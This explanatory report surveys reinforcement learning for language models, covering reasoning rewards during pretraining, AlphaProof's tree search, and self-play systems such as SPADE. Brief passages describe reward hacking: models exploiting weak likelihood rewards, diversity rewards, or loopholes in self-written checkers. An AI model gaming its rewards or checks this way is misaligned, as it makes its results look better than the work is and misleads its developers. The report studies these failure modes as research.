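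On a 12-billion-parameter NVIDIA model, RLP averaged 61.3% and the baseline 42.8%, even though the baseline had trained on more data. RLP started from a checkpoint trained on 19.8 trillion tokens and used another 250 million, while the baseline was the finished model, trained on 20 trillion. On one mathematics competition, however, the score fell from 70.6% with the baseline to 57.2% with RLP.

Hatamizadeh and colleagues also ran RPT on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, with the same data and number of rewarded positions as RLP. The model's mathematics score rose from 36.0% to 46.0% with RLP but only to 36.7% with RPT, so RPT hardly helped a model that had not already learned to reason.

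### The price of a thought

Next-token training gets a signal from every token of a text in a single pass. RPT generates eight thoughts of up to 8,192 tokens each to get a signal from one position. RLP generates 16 thoughts of up to 2,048 tokens each, so it rewarded only one randomly chosen token per document. In the 170-million-token run, it rewarded about 100,000 tokens, or one in 1,700. Each rewarded token took as much compute as next-token training on nearly 60,000 tokens, by the estimate in *RLP*. Rewarding every position in the same text would take about as much compute as training on 10 trillion tokens, two-thirds as many as the largest K2-Horizon model was pretrained on.

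Using fewer thoughts would save money, and cutting them from 16 to four per position lowered the average score only from 42.2% to 41.4%. Shortening the thoughts lowered the score much more. A limit of 1,024 tokens gave 38.9%, and a limit of 512 gave 24.7%, well below the 34.0% of the untrained starting model.

The other way to save compute is to reward only the positions where thinking is likely to help. *Likelihood scoring for continuations of mathematical text* (Ranard, 2026) explains that most positions are poor candidates because predicting a typical token better is mainly a matter of surface detail, such as which synonym an author prefers. RPT used a small model to find hard positions, keeping those where that model's next-token entropy was high.

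This filter worked on competition mathematics but not on Wikipedia, where *PretrainZero* (Xing, Fan and colleagues, 2025) found that training on high-entropy tokens collapsed and choosing positions at random worked better. Entropy doesn't distinguish tokens that take thought to predict from arbitrary ones, such as a stranger's date of birth. When the token is arbitrary, every attempt tends to fail, so GRPO gets no training signal.

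Xing and colleagues therefore trained the model to choose its own positions. It first picks a few words in a paragraph to hide, then tries several times to recover them. Each attempt earns a reward of 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. The choice of words earns one minus the share of successful attempts, or zero if all of them fail. With eight attempts, the choice earns 0.875 if the model recovers the words once and 0.125 if it recovers them seven times. This pushes the model towards words that are difficult but possible to recover. Hiding several words at once also gives each set of thoughts more to predict, although a longer span is harder to match exactly.

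### Rewarding whole passages

A longer target makes better use of each thought, but an exact match becomes unlikely because there are many ways to write the same sentence. In *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) had a model at Tencent predict the next sentence, or a missing sentence in the middle, and used a second language model to judge whether the prediction meant the same as the original. Comparing against a single sentence proved too strict because the model often wrote more than one, so they gave the judge several sentences of the original and accepted any prediction that matched the beginning of that passage.

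The models were first given supervised fine-tuning on instructions, and the corpus included selected mathematics questions with answers. Training from that point raised Qwen3-4B's score from 59.7% to 64.8% on MMLU-Pro and from 20.6% to 27.2% on the 2024 AIME. The main results don't include a comparison with a model trained with the next-token loss on the same text or with the same compute.

RLP's kind of reward can also score a passage without a judge, by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens. If each token in a 100-token passage has a probability of 0.5, the whole passage has a probability of about $10^{-30}$, which is too small to be a useful reward. A thought that raises each token's probability to 0.6 still leaves the passage's probability near zero, but raises the logarithm of that probability by about 18. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026)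 describes a related method, VR-CLI, that rewards plans for how much they help predict the next chapter of a book.

It is less certain whether such rewards teach the model to think. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt et al., 2026) rewarded thoughts by the log-probability of a reference answer and also trained the model directly on that answer. For short mathematical answers, this did at least as well as ordinary right-or-wrong rewards. For long answers such as proofs, the thoughts shrank early in training and stayed short, and the results only matched SFT. Forcing the model to keep thinking made the results worse. The direct training, which RLP omits, may partly explain why the thoughts shrank, because it lets the model improve its answers without thinking.

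A passage reward can also allow shortcuts, since text can raise the probability of a continuation without predicting it. Ranard tested this on 1,363 unfinished equations from recent physics and mathematics papers. A language model forecast the rest of each equation, and a separate model scored how much the forecast helped predict the real ending. Forecasts from every model tested helped more than the same amount of text copied from earlier in the paper, and models forecast better when they reasoned for longer. Ranard then created a tougher control by fine-tuning the scorer to predict such papers without forecasts. Of two OpenAI models, only the stronger, GPT-5.5, beat this control. GPT-5.4 nano did not, so its forecasts may have helped mainly by showing the scorer what such equations look like. Ranard did not train a model on this score, and RL would be much more likely to exploit any weakness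 in it.

### How much of the gain survives

Later post-training shrank the lead in four of these five comparisons (all figures in percentage points):

| Method and model | Compared with | Test | Lead before post-training | Lead after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPT, 14 billion parameters | The starting model | 200 reasoning questions | 5.1 | 5.6 |
| RLP, 1.7 billion | Next-token training on the same text | Eight-test average | 3.6 | 2.2 |
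| RLP, 12 billion | The finished base model | Published average | 18.5 | 2.8 |
| Li and colleagues, 4 billion | The model after SFT | AIME 2024 | 6.6 | 2.3 |
| Xing and colleagues, 4 billion | The base model | Mathematics average | 10.6 | 2.8 |

Models evidently learn many of the same things in post-training, such as reasoning at length before answering. RPT's lead did not shrink, perhaps because its starting model could already reason at length and the later RL, on only 256 problems, raised both models by two points or less. A lead of two or three points could still be useful, but in most of these comparisons the rewarded model used more compute. The exception is the 12-billion-parameter model, whose baseline was trained on about 200 billion more tokens. Even in that comparison, the baseline scored higher after post-training on one of the two science averages, which was based on four sampled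 attempts per question.

### Rewards before pretraining is finished

*From P(y|x) to P(y)* (2026) criticises rewards for predicting text because they are a proxy for task success, which is what developers want. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) tested how early in pretraining a model can learn from task rewards. They pretrained a one-billion-parameter model from scratch on 50 billion tokens, a fifth of them mathematics, saving checkpoints during training. From each checkpoint, they ran GRPO on mathematics problems with known answers.

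After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, RL raised accuracy on school mathematics from about 2% to 18%. Some runs from checkpoints between 4 and 10 billion tokens never improved, and the 18% excludes them. From 10 billion tokens on, RL alone matched SFT followed by RL when SFT used one solution per problem. SFT followed by RL did better when SFT used all of the roughly 23 solutions available per problem.

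RL was less effective on harder competition problems. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical and reasoning text to pretraining increased the gain from RL much more than making the model four times larger did. This fits the zero-reward problem, since RL can start early only on problems that next-token training has already taught the model to solve some of the time. Each RL run branched off from pretraining, so the experiment shows how early in pretraining rewards can work, but not whether using them early produces a better finished model.

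*Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026), from Meta, comes closer to replacing the pretraining objective. The method works through ordinary documents 128 tokens at a time. At each step, a stronger, post-trained model compares the original continuation, a rewritten version and the new model's own attempts. The new model then trains to prefer the best continuation to the worst. Early on, its own attempts are poor, so it learns mostly from the original and rewritten text, but later its attempts begin to be judged best.

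This worked for a 1.4-billion-parameter model even from random parameters. Compared with standard pretraining, it raised the model's win rate in quality comparisons by 31.1 points and improved safety scores by a relative 14.4%. When training instead continued from an already pretrained model, the model's text won up to 86.3% of quality comparisons against the standard baseline. However, these rewards do not come from the text alone. Part of the gain is knowledge from the stronger model, which first had to be trained in the usual way.

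## Does AlphaZero-style tree search work for language models?

Tree search works very well for formal proofs, where software can carry out every step and check the result. In ordinary text its gains have been much smaller, and DeepSeek tried it for R1 but abandoned it. Perhaps reasoning models already do their searching in the text they write, or tree search may need better value functions. Each explanation has some evidence behind it.

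### How AlphaProof learned to prove theorems

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A Lean proof is usually a series of tactics, which are commands that change what is left to prove. For example, one tactic replaces the goal "P and Q" with two goals, P and Q. Lean runs each tactic, reports the remaining goals, and accepts the theorem once there are none.

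AlphaProof's network has 3 billion parameters and, like AlphaZero's, two outputs. It suggests tactics and estimates how many more steps the proof will take. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, describe three stages of training:

1. Pretraining on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, with roughly 50 passes through the data.
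2. SFT on about 300,000 steps from human proofs in Mathlib, Lean's main library. This took only about 10 TPU-days. (A TPU is Google's AI chip, and a TPU-day is one chip running for a day.)
3. RL on about 80 million problems, which took about 80,000 TPU-days.

The third stage needed far more problems than people had ever written in Lean, because each theorem is a new starting position, whereas every game of Go starts from the same empty board. Hubert and colleagues fine-tuned a Gemini model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean, producing many versions of each. The translation took about 100,000 TPU-days, more than the RL. On a test of 50 Olympiad problems, the translator got 60% right at the first attempt. Mistakes did little harm, because a mistranslated problem is still a precise statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove.

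During RL, a scheduling program picked a statement and randomly assigned AlphaProof either to prove it or to disprove it. AlphaProof then ran a tree search until it found a proof or disproof, or used up its search budget. The program favoured new problems and those that AlphaProof solved only some of the time, and it set a larger budget for problems that AlphaProof kept failing to solve.

Only AlphaProof's successful attempts changed its network. The network learned to predict the tactics in those attempts with the cross-entropy loss, and 10% of the training examples still came from Mathlib. AlphaProof's policy training is therefore next-token training on its own verified successes, with some human demonstrations mixed in. AlphaZero instead learns from the search's visit counts in every game, including the ones it loses.

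### Searching for a proof

AlphaProof's reward is −1 for each tactic, so the value $V$ of a choice is minus the number of steps it leaves in the proof, counting the tactic itself. The search turns this into a score between 0 and 1:

$$Q(s,a)=\gamma^{-V(s,a)-1}$$

Here $s$ is the current set of goals, $a$ is a tactic, and $\gamma$ is a constant slightly below 1. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9. A tactic that finishes the proof has a value of −1 and scores 1. A tactic that begins a ten-step proof has a value of −10 and scores $0.9^9$, or about 0.39. This score replaces the average value in AlphaZero's selection formula.

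Three other changes adapt the search to proofs:

- There is no fixed list of legal tactics, so the network samples a few at each position. It samples more at positions that the search visits often.
- If a tactic splits a goal into parts, AlphaProof has to prove all of them. The value is that of the longest part, so parts that need three and eight steps have a joint value of −8. The search gives priority to the part that looks hardest.
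- AlphaZero has to commit to a move before its opponent replies. AlphaProof has no opponent, so it keeps one tree for the whole attempt and can return to any earlier point.

When the search fails to solve a problem, AlphaProof can continue training on that problem. A Gemini model writes variants of it, such as special cases, generalisations and possible intermediate results, then writes further variants of the promising ones, producing hundreds of thousands of related problems. AlphaProof runs its usual RL on these and the original until it solves the original or the budget runs out. The easier variants provide rewards when the original provides none. Prakash and Buvanesh similarly got training to work on a graph-search task by including easier versions of it.

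### What the extra compute bought

Hubert and colleagues tested AlphaProof on high-school competition problems (miniF2F), 258 past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, and 189 from the Putnam, an undergraduate competition. The Olympiad set leaves out geometry, which Mathlib did not cover well enough. The table gives the percentage solved:

| Average compute per problem | miniF2F | Olympiad | Putnam |
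|---|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 96.3 | 33.2 | 27.9 |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 97.7 | 43.7 | 39.4 |
| Training on variants, 50 TPU-days | 97.5 | 53.9 | 45.5 |
| Training on variants, 500 TPU-days | 99.6 | 58.3 | 56.1 |

On the Olympiad problems, giving AlphaProof 360 times as much search raised the share it solved by 10.5 percentage points. Training on variants of the problems added another 10.2 points, but took 100 times as much compute as the larger search. With that largest budget, AlphaProof solved 75.7% of the number theory problems and 72.6% of the algebra problems, but only 20.3% of the combinatorics problems.

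The main RL stage made the search far more efficient. The final network solved about 30% of the Olympiad problems with 300 simulations. Earlier versions solved fewer, even with much more search. As in AlphaZero, the network had learned to directly suggest many of the steps that once took a long search to find.

At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest, which only five human contestants solved. For each problem it solved, it trained on variants of that problem for two to three days. Another DeepMind system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score one point short of gold.

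AlphaProof relied on experts to translate the problems into Lean by hand, and they could not translate one of the combinatorics problems during the first day. Four of the five problems also asked for an answer as well as a proof, such as "find all functions that...". For these, a Gemini model proposed 500 candidate answers per problem, and AlphaProof ruled out as many as it could before looking for a full proof. It quickly disproved 98% or more of the wrong answers on two problems, but only 7% on the hardest.

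AlphaProof also solved far more problems than language models that write out a whole proof. With two TPU-minutes per problem, it solved 27.9% of the Putnam problems, compared with 5.3% for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which writes its reasoning and its formal proof together. The two systems also differ in training data and compute, so search may explain only part of the gap.

AlphaProof could follow AlphaZero so closely because Lean supplies most of what a board game does. Lean can compute the exact result of each tactic, return to any earlier position, and check with certainty whether the proof is complete. It doesn't supply a starting position or an evenly matched opponent, as a game does, so AlphaProof instead used the 80 million translated problems and a scheduler that kept choosing problems of the right difficulty.

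### Searching over sentences

Ordinary text has no rules that divide it into moves, so Feng, Wan and colleagues (2023) considered two ways to divide it in *AlphaZero-Like Tree-Search can Guide Large Language Model Decoding and Training*. If each token is a move, the search can list every option, but the tree becomes very deep. Using sentences as moves makes the tree much shallower, but there are far too many possible sentences to list, so the model samples a few and the search cannot consider any others. For school mathematics, they allowed up to six sentences at each point and a depth of up to eight sentences.

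The search also needs a value function to judge unfinished answers. Earlier methods prompted a large language model to rate these answers, which was not always reliable. Feng and colleagues trained a value function instead. They sampled many answers to problems with known solutions, graded them, and trained a copy of the model with an extra output to predict the final grade from each partial answer. The rest of the method follows AlphaZero's search, with sentences as moves.

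They also proposed a training loop that uses the search to generate answers to the training questions, trains the model on the correct answers with SFT, and uses all the answers, right and wrong, to help retrain the value function. This is expert iteration, although the model is trained only on the text of the correct answers and not on how the search divided its visits.

More search should give better answers, but Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs*, found that it can make them worse. They used the same method on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and compared AlphaZero's way of choosing sentences with a new one (accuracy in per cent):

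| Tokens used | AlphaZero's rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| 500 to 2,000 | 56.0 | 55.1 |
| 6,000 to 8,000 | 56.7 | 57.9 |
| 16,000 to 18,000 | 53.6 | 58.4 |

With the largest budget, AlphaZero's rule did no better than the much simpler method of sampling 32 separate answers and keeping the one with the highest value. That method scored 53.4% with about a fifth of the tokens. Ugadiarov and colleagues saw in the search trees behind the wrong answers that the search kept returning to a few sentences and neglected alternatives that might have been better, and that this got worse with larger budgets.

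The new rule, sequential halving, gives every remaining candidate the same number of simulations in each round, then drops the worse half. Suppose there are eight candidate sentences and 24 simulations, split into three rounds of eight. In the first round, each candidate gets one simulation, and the search drops the worst four. The remaining four get two simulations each, and the search drops two more. The last two get four simulations each, and the search picks the better one. The method also adds random noise when choosing the candidates, which keeps the selection varied. In a separate test, it scored 60.1%. Going back to AlphaZero's rule for the first choice lowered the score by 4.7 points, while removing the noise lowered it by 1.7.

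The value function was the same under both rules, so a poor value function cannot fully explain why more search hurt performance. Even with the new rule, using roughly ten times as many tokens raised the score by only about three points. The experiments used Llama2-7B, a 2023 model that is very weak by current standards, so a modern model might benefit more or less.

### Why DeepSeek gave up on tree search

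DeepSeek tried the full AlphaZero loop while developing R1. It prompted the model to divide its answers into marked steps, searched over the steps with a value model, and trained both models on the answers the search found. *DeepSeek-R1* gives two reasons why this did not scale.

The first difficulty is the number of possible continuations. Two moves in Go allow about 130,000 combinations, while two tokens from K2-Horizon's vocabulary allow 63 billion. DeepSeek limited how far the search could extend each position, but the model could then get stuck on solutions that were better only than similar ones.

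The second reason is that the search relies on a value model to guide every step. AlphaGo kept improving because its value function kept improving, but DeepSeek found it very hard to train a model that could judge individual steps in a text.

DeepSeek gives no figures for these trials and warns that its failure does not prove the approach unworkable. It found that tree search could still improve answers after training, given a good value model. R1 had room for improvement on the 2024 AIME, where a single attempt was correct 79.8% of the time, but at least one of 64 attempts was correct on 90.0% of the problems. Taking the most common answer among 64 attempts, which needs no value model, already raised accuracy to 86.7%.

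### Search during reinforcement learning

Later methods use tree search only to find better rollouts for RL. *DeepSearch* (2025) makes each move a block of 256 tokens, so an answer of up to 16,384 tokens is at most 64 moves long. In its tests, longer blocks left the tree with fewer branches and made it less likely to contain a correct solution.

In *OPTS-TTPO* (Lu, Weng and colleagues, 2026), the model writes complete answers. A value function then estimates where in an answer a new continuation would bring the largest improvement, and the model starts again from there. The current model writes every token, so the data is on-policy, but the branches distort the averages. If an answer has three different endings, the endings would together count three times as much as the beginning. Lu and colleagues correct this by giving each ending a weight of one third. As they added 15 extra continuations,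 the relative error in the average gradient rose from 0.13 to 0.49 without such weights but stayed at about 0.12 to 0.13 with them.

Lu and colleagues used search to train four Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, and compared it with PPO given the same number of rollouts. Search raised average accuracy on six mathematics tests by a modest 0.7 to 2.3 points, and the trained models did not need search to answer. On the strongest of the four models, a variant of GRPO without search did about as well (68.9% against 68.8%).

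Another experiment by Lu and colleagues suggests how much the search depends on its guide. They let a trained 1.7-billion-parameter model restart its answers up to 15 times. The average reward rose by 0.119 when the search could check which answers were correct, but by only 0.025 when it had only the learned value function to guide it. The comparison exaggerates the value function's weakness, because a search that can check answers can keep any branch that reaches a correct one. Still, a majority vote guided by the value function beat independent sampling by only about one point, whether the model made eight attempts or 128.

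### Writing the search out as text

A language model can also search within its own answer. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek and colleagues, 2024) compares this with ordinary tree search, using a 2.7-billion-parameter model trained only on written records of board games. Given a chess position, the model lists the legal moves and estimates the chance of winning with each. It can also work out the position after a move, so it can look ahead without chess software.

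Without search, the model had an estimated chess rating of 2,923. An external program that ran MCTS with the model's predictions raised this to 2,988 with 100 simulations and 3,209 with 2,000. (These ratings are rough, because the search was too slow for the time limits on which the scale is based.)

Schultz and colleagues built the internal version by fine-tuning the model on small search trees written out as text. The model could then write a whole tree in a single answer, listing the best moves, following each one to the opponent's replies, and using the results to choose. In one position it initially ranked a different move first, but it found the only winning move after looking one move further. It played better when it wrote larger trees.

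Both versions relied on very accurate value estimates, which for chess were learned from labels produced by Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human. Schultz and colleagues leave open how to build a comparable value function for general conversation.

### Teaching search to a general model

Molfetta and colleagues designed Self-Play Search Distillation to carry search behavior over from games to mathematics. They trained a MuZero-like program by self-play for each of four simple board games, including Connect Four, then recorded each program's searches as it played. Software checked each record by replaying it and turned it into text that gives the chosen move, an alternative, a likely reply and their consequences. The full set contains about 15,600 examples, a fifth of which are questions about the position, such as which moves are legal.

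The best results came from a form of on-policy distillation in which the student receives only the position, while the teacher, a frozen model, also receives the expert's explanation. The student receives no search results at test time, and the training includes no mathematics.

Even so, the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base on six mathematics tests rose from 24.1% to 36.6%. Search explains only a small part of this. In a control experiment, the moves and explanations came from a simple program that follows fixed rules and never looks ahead. Training was otherwise the same, and the score still reached 33.9%. The table shows the results for all the models (average mathematics score in per cent):

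| Model | Before training | Control without search | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 24.1 | 33.9 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 48.3 | 51.0 | 51.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 74.9 | 74.9 | 75.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.5 | 19.3 | 19.2 |

The control produced almost four-fifths of the gain on Qwen3-4B-Base. Much of the improvement may come from learning to reason before answering and to give the answer in the required format, which a base model does unreliably. That would explain why Qwen3-8B gained almost nothing with its thinking mode on. It wouldn't explain why Llama, which started with the lowest score, did not improve.

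The remaining 2.7 points on Qwen3-4B-Base could be a real benefit of search. On games outside the training set, the same model won 45% of the time after training with search and 35% after the control. Using a wider variety of game rules also raised its mathematics score to 39.2%. But none of the other models scored even half a point higher in mathematics with search than with the control.

### Do reasoning models already search?

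Long reasoning often looks like a search. R1-Zero, for example, checked its work and tried other approaches. Mathematics results from 2025 suggest that strong models can succeed without a separate tree search. That July, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad from general language models that wrote their proofs in ordinary language. Neither announcement described a search like AlphaZero's, though Google's model explored several solutions in parallel. The announcements gave too little detail to rule out tree search during training.

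Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, tested whether language models use the searches they write in their reasoning. The models played a game in which players take turns placing pieces on a board of four rows and nine columns, and the first to get four in a row wins. The researchers extracted trees of the moves the models had considered from 9,696 turns by the 14 models whose full reasoning was available.

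Models that considered more moves won more often. For example, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B wrote larger search trees and played better when it had a larger reasoning budget. The number of first moves a model considered was what mattered. Looking further ahead made no measurable difference once the researchers controlled for that number.

Chen and colleagues then compared two explanations of how the models chose their moves. The first is that a model follows each line of play to its end and carries the result back, as a tree search does. The second is that it judges only the position right after its own move. The second explanation predicted the choices better for every model they tested.

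They also deleted parts of the reasoning from three models and let them choose again. Removing everything about the chosen move changed the decision in 32% to 60% of cases. When they put back only the paragraphs about the move and its immediate consequences, the decision changed in less than 5% of cases. Putting back the analysis of what might happen several moves later made almost no difference, so the models barely used that analysis even though they had written it.

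This test could miss some of the influence of deeper analysis. If a model looks far ahead and then writes down a judgment of its first move, deleting the deeper analysis may leave that judgment in place. The test also covers only one game, and ignoring distant positions may be sensible for a model that often predicts them wrongly. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that reasoning models have learned AlphaZero's algorithm, and it suggests that long reasoning is more a substitute for tree search than a version of it.

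The case for better value functions is stronger. Search brought large gains in chess, where Stockfish supplied the values, and in Lean, where a value has an exact meaning and every finished proof supplies correct examples. The gains were small in ordinary text, where the value function had to learn from final answers alone. Good values would not be enough, though, since Ugadiarov and colleagues also had to change how the search allocated its compute, and AlphaProof needed further training for its hardest problems.

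Tree search is also harder to use with agents that work on long tasks, because it has to return to earlier positions and try something else. An agent can do this after editing a code repository, by restoring a saved copy, but not after sending an email.

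## Can self-play take the place of human text?

Self-play has not replaced human text so far. It can supply many of the problems that people would otherwise have to write for RL, but nearly every language model that uses it was first pretrained on human text. An experiment published in September 2026 trained models without human data, and what they learned carried over to real text, images and sound, but the models were tiny. David Silver, who worked on AlphaGo, AlphaZero and AlphaStar, has founded a company on the bet that human data is unnecessary.

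### Three methods with one name

Researchers use "self-play" for three quite different ways of training a language model.

SPIN (2024) trains a model to distinguish human demonstrations from its own answers. The previous version of the model answers each prompt, and training raises the probability of the human answer relative to the model's answer. The new version then writes the answers for the next round. The model stops improving once its answers match the demonstrations, so SPIN can get more out of human examples but cannot replace them.

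SPIRAL (2025) is closer to AlphaZero. A model plays multi-turn, zero-sum text games against itself. One role may be easier than the other, so SPIRAL calculates advantages separately for each. If the player who moves first wins 60% of games, and rewards are +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the first player averages +0.2 and the second −0.2. Subtracting these averages makes a win worth +0.8 to the first player and +1.2 to the second, which corrects for the benefit of going first.

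Self-play on simple games is useful only if the skills transfer to other tasks. The scores may overstate that transfer, since most of the mathematics gain in Molfetta and colleagues' board-game experiment did not depend on look-ahead.

In Absolute Zero (2025), a single model writes problems and solves them, and a program checks the answers. The "zero" means that this training uses no human-written problems, although the model has already been pretrained on human text. *Self-play and autocurricula in the age of agents*, a blog post from the investment firm Amplify Partners, calls the paper's mathematics results impressive but says that no such method has yet worked at industrial scale.

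### How SPADE sets its own tasks

Most such systems write single questions with one final answer. *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes whole environments. These take many steps to solve, which makes the system more relevant to long tasks. Each environment is a Python program that sets up a starting state, responds to each action and gives out the reward. A simple one might choose a secret five-letter word, show which letters of each guess are right, and give a reward of 1 if the player finds the word within six tries.

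One model plays two roles, designer and solver:

1. The designer reads a passage from a human-written document and some earlier environments that the solver found hard. It then writes a new environment, and software discards any that do not run.
2. The designer writes a hint that gives the key idea but not the answer.
3. The solver plays the environment 16 times with the hint and 16 times without it.
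4. GRPO updates the model on both roles. The solver's reward is its score in the plays without the hint.

The designer's reward depends partly on how much the hint helped:

$$r_D(e)=\bar r(e\mid h)-\bar r(e)$$

Here $\bar r(e\mid h)$ is the solver's average reward in environment $e$ with hint $h$, and $\bar r(e)$ is its average without the hint. In one task about audio settings, the solver averaged 0.30 without the hint and 0.65 with it, a gap of 0.35. The gap is close to zero if the solver has already mastered the task or if the task is impossible, because the hint doesn't help in either case.

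Used alone, though, the gap would give the highest reward to tasks that GRPO can't learn from. It is largest when the solver always fails without the hint and always succeeds with it, but the solver trains only on the plays without the hint. SPADE therefore gives the gap a weight of 40% and gives the other 60% to a term that is highest when the solver wins 40% to 60% of its plays.

Liu and colleagues compared SPADE with RL on two fixed sets of tasks. The starting model wrote one set before training began. People designed the other, RLVE, which has 400 environments with adjustable difficulty. The table gives average scores on eight tests of mathematics, science, programming and puzzles, in per cent:

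| Model | Before training | Fixed tasks by the same model | RLVE | SPADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 38.9 | 39.9 | 42.5 | 44.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.8 | 51.0 | 53.8 | 55.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 50.2 | 51.4 | 53.0 | 58.3 |

SPADE's lead over the human-designed tasks was less than two points on the smaller models and 5.3 points on the largest. Part of that larger lead came from RLVE lowering the model's score on four of the eight tests. SPADE's gains were mostly on puzzles that resemble its training games. The largest model rose from 45.0% to 63.3% on one set of mathematical puzzles, but only from 61.5% to 62.8% on the 2025 AIME. On both smaller models, RLVE did better than SPADE on the AIME.

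In a second experiment, the designer wrote simulated tools and a series of user requests. The largest model's score rose from 62.0% to 75.9% on ACEBench-Agent, a test of using tools over several steps, and from 49.0% to 52.6% on τ²-bench, which simulates customer service. The designer's instructions asked for the same general kind of task as these tests, though it was never given the test questions. This experiment also didn't include a model retrained on fixed tasks for comparison, so it is harder to tell how much of the gain came from letting the model design the tasks.

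### What goes wrong

A designer can write tasks that are too easy, impossible or all alike, and its checkers can be wrong. Liu and colleagues tested remedies for some of these problems by changing parts of SPADE on the largest model:

| Version | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| Full SPADE | 58.3 |
| A different reward for the designer | 55.9 |
| No human documents | 53.5 |
| No memory of earlier environments | 53.2 |
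| Fixed tasks written by GPT-5.5 | 53.0 |
| Starting model | 50.2 |
| No training of the designer and no memory | 40.5 |

(Each score comes from the version's best checkpoint on these same tests, which flatters all of them.)

The alternative reward measured how far the solver's success rate on a task was from its recent average on similar tasks. If that average is 50%, a task the solver always solves earns the same reward as one it always fails, although the solver learns nothing from either. The reward based on hints avoids this problem, but on the two smaller models the hints lowered the solver's score for long stretches of training. Those models still improved, perhaps mainly because of the term for difficulty.

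Even in the full system, only about a third of the environments were useful by the end of training, meaning that the solver won between 20% and 80% of its plays in them. The others were too easy, too hard or failed to run. The variants did worse, and their share of useful environments fell during training.

The loss of variety was more dramatic. Without human documents to read, the designer wrote the same rotating-maze task 41 times in a row. By a standard measure of diversity, 100 of its environments had the variety of about four distinct ones, compared with 68 for full SPADE. Liu and colleagues cite a similar finding by Hamish Ivison. In his experiments, rewarding diversity worked only until the model learned to exploit the rewards. Showing the model outside documents worked longest, so the best remedy tested for narrow self-play is more human text.

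Faulty checkers are the least settled problem, because SPADE's designer writes the code that marks the solver's work. The software confirms that each environment runs. For the tool tasks, it also tests every success criterion from several starting states, and a language model judges whether the tools can satisfy each one. These checks can catch impossible tasks, but they do not show that the code rejects wrong answers. The designer's reward gives some protection, because if a checker accepts everything, the solver always wins and the designer earns little. But if the solver finds a loophole in about half its plays, the win rate looks ideal. The gains on outside tests suggest that enough checkers were right for training to work, but they do not show that errors were rare.

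In formal mathematics, Lean can check proofs independently, so the model can game only the choice of problems. SGS, a recent theorem-proving method, adds a frozen model that scores the proposed theorems to stop the proposer from drifting towards useless ones.

### Pretraining on self-play alone

SPADE's Qwen3 models were pretrained on human text, and the designer read human-written documents. Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) used no human text in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*. They note that most earlier self-play for language models started with pretrained models, and name one exception, a 2024 system for formal mathematics.

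One experiment trained two small networks, a generator and a learner, from random parameters. The generator writes short programs in a minimal programming language that can in principle express any computation. Each program outputs a sequence of bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255. The learner trains on these sequences with the ordinary next-token loss, treating each byte as a token.

The obvious reward for the generator would be how badly the learner predicts a sequence. Cowsik and colleagues rejected it, because a program can earn that reward by outputting random bytes, which are hard to predict but contain nothing to learn. Their reward instead asks whether a sequence would push the learner in the direction it has already been moving:

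$$r=\left|\big\langle \nabla_\theta L(y;\theta_e),\; P\odot(\theta_{e/2}-\theta_e)\big\rangle\right|$$

Here $\nabla_\theta L(y;\theta_e)$ is the gradient of the learner's loss on sequence $y$ in round $e$. The difference $\theta_{e/2}-\theta_e$ is how far the learner's parameters have moved since round $e/2$. $P$ rescales each parameter as the optimizer does, and the angle brackets mean multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the results.

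Suppose the learner has only two parameters, $P$ is 1 for both, and the difference is (3, 0). A sequence the learner has mastered has a tiny gradient, say (0.1, 0), and earns 0.3. Random bytes might have a large gradient in an unrelated direction, such as (0, 5), and earn 0. A sequence with gradient (2, 1) earns 6 because it extends what the learner has been learning.

The generator learns from this reward through RL, with a KL penalty towards random programs. It also trains on its best programs with a next-token loss weighted by reward, so the method still uses next-token training even though self-play replaces the human text here.

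By round 512, the generator had written about half a million new programs, including some that output Fibonacci and geometric sequences. The researchers found neither kind of sequence in the output of 164 million random programs. The learner could also pick up new tasks, such as reversing a string or adding two numbers, from examples in its input.

The learner also got better at predicting real data, although it never trained on any. According to the fitted curve, the part of its loss on web text that more compute can remove fell by about a quarter for each tenfold increase in compute. Published curves for models trained on text imply a fall of 10% to 20%. But the learner's loss also has a higher floor that no amount of self-play removes, so the faster fall doesn't mean that self-play is as good as text. Cowsik and colleagues attribute that floor to facts about the world, which the learner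 cannot discover from its own programs.

In absolute terms, the learner still predicts web text poorly. In a test with one-million-parameter models, it needed 5.34 bits to encode each byte. Guessing uniformly takes 8 bits, and knowing only how often each character occurs in English would take about 4.5. Learners trained on random programs needed 7.75 bits, so the generator clearly helped. But when the researchers shuffled the rewards among the programs, the learner needed 5.96 bits, so about three-quarters of the improvement did not depend on rewarding the right programs.

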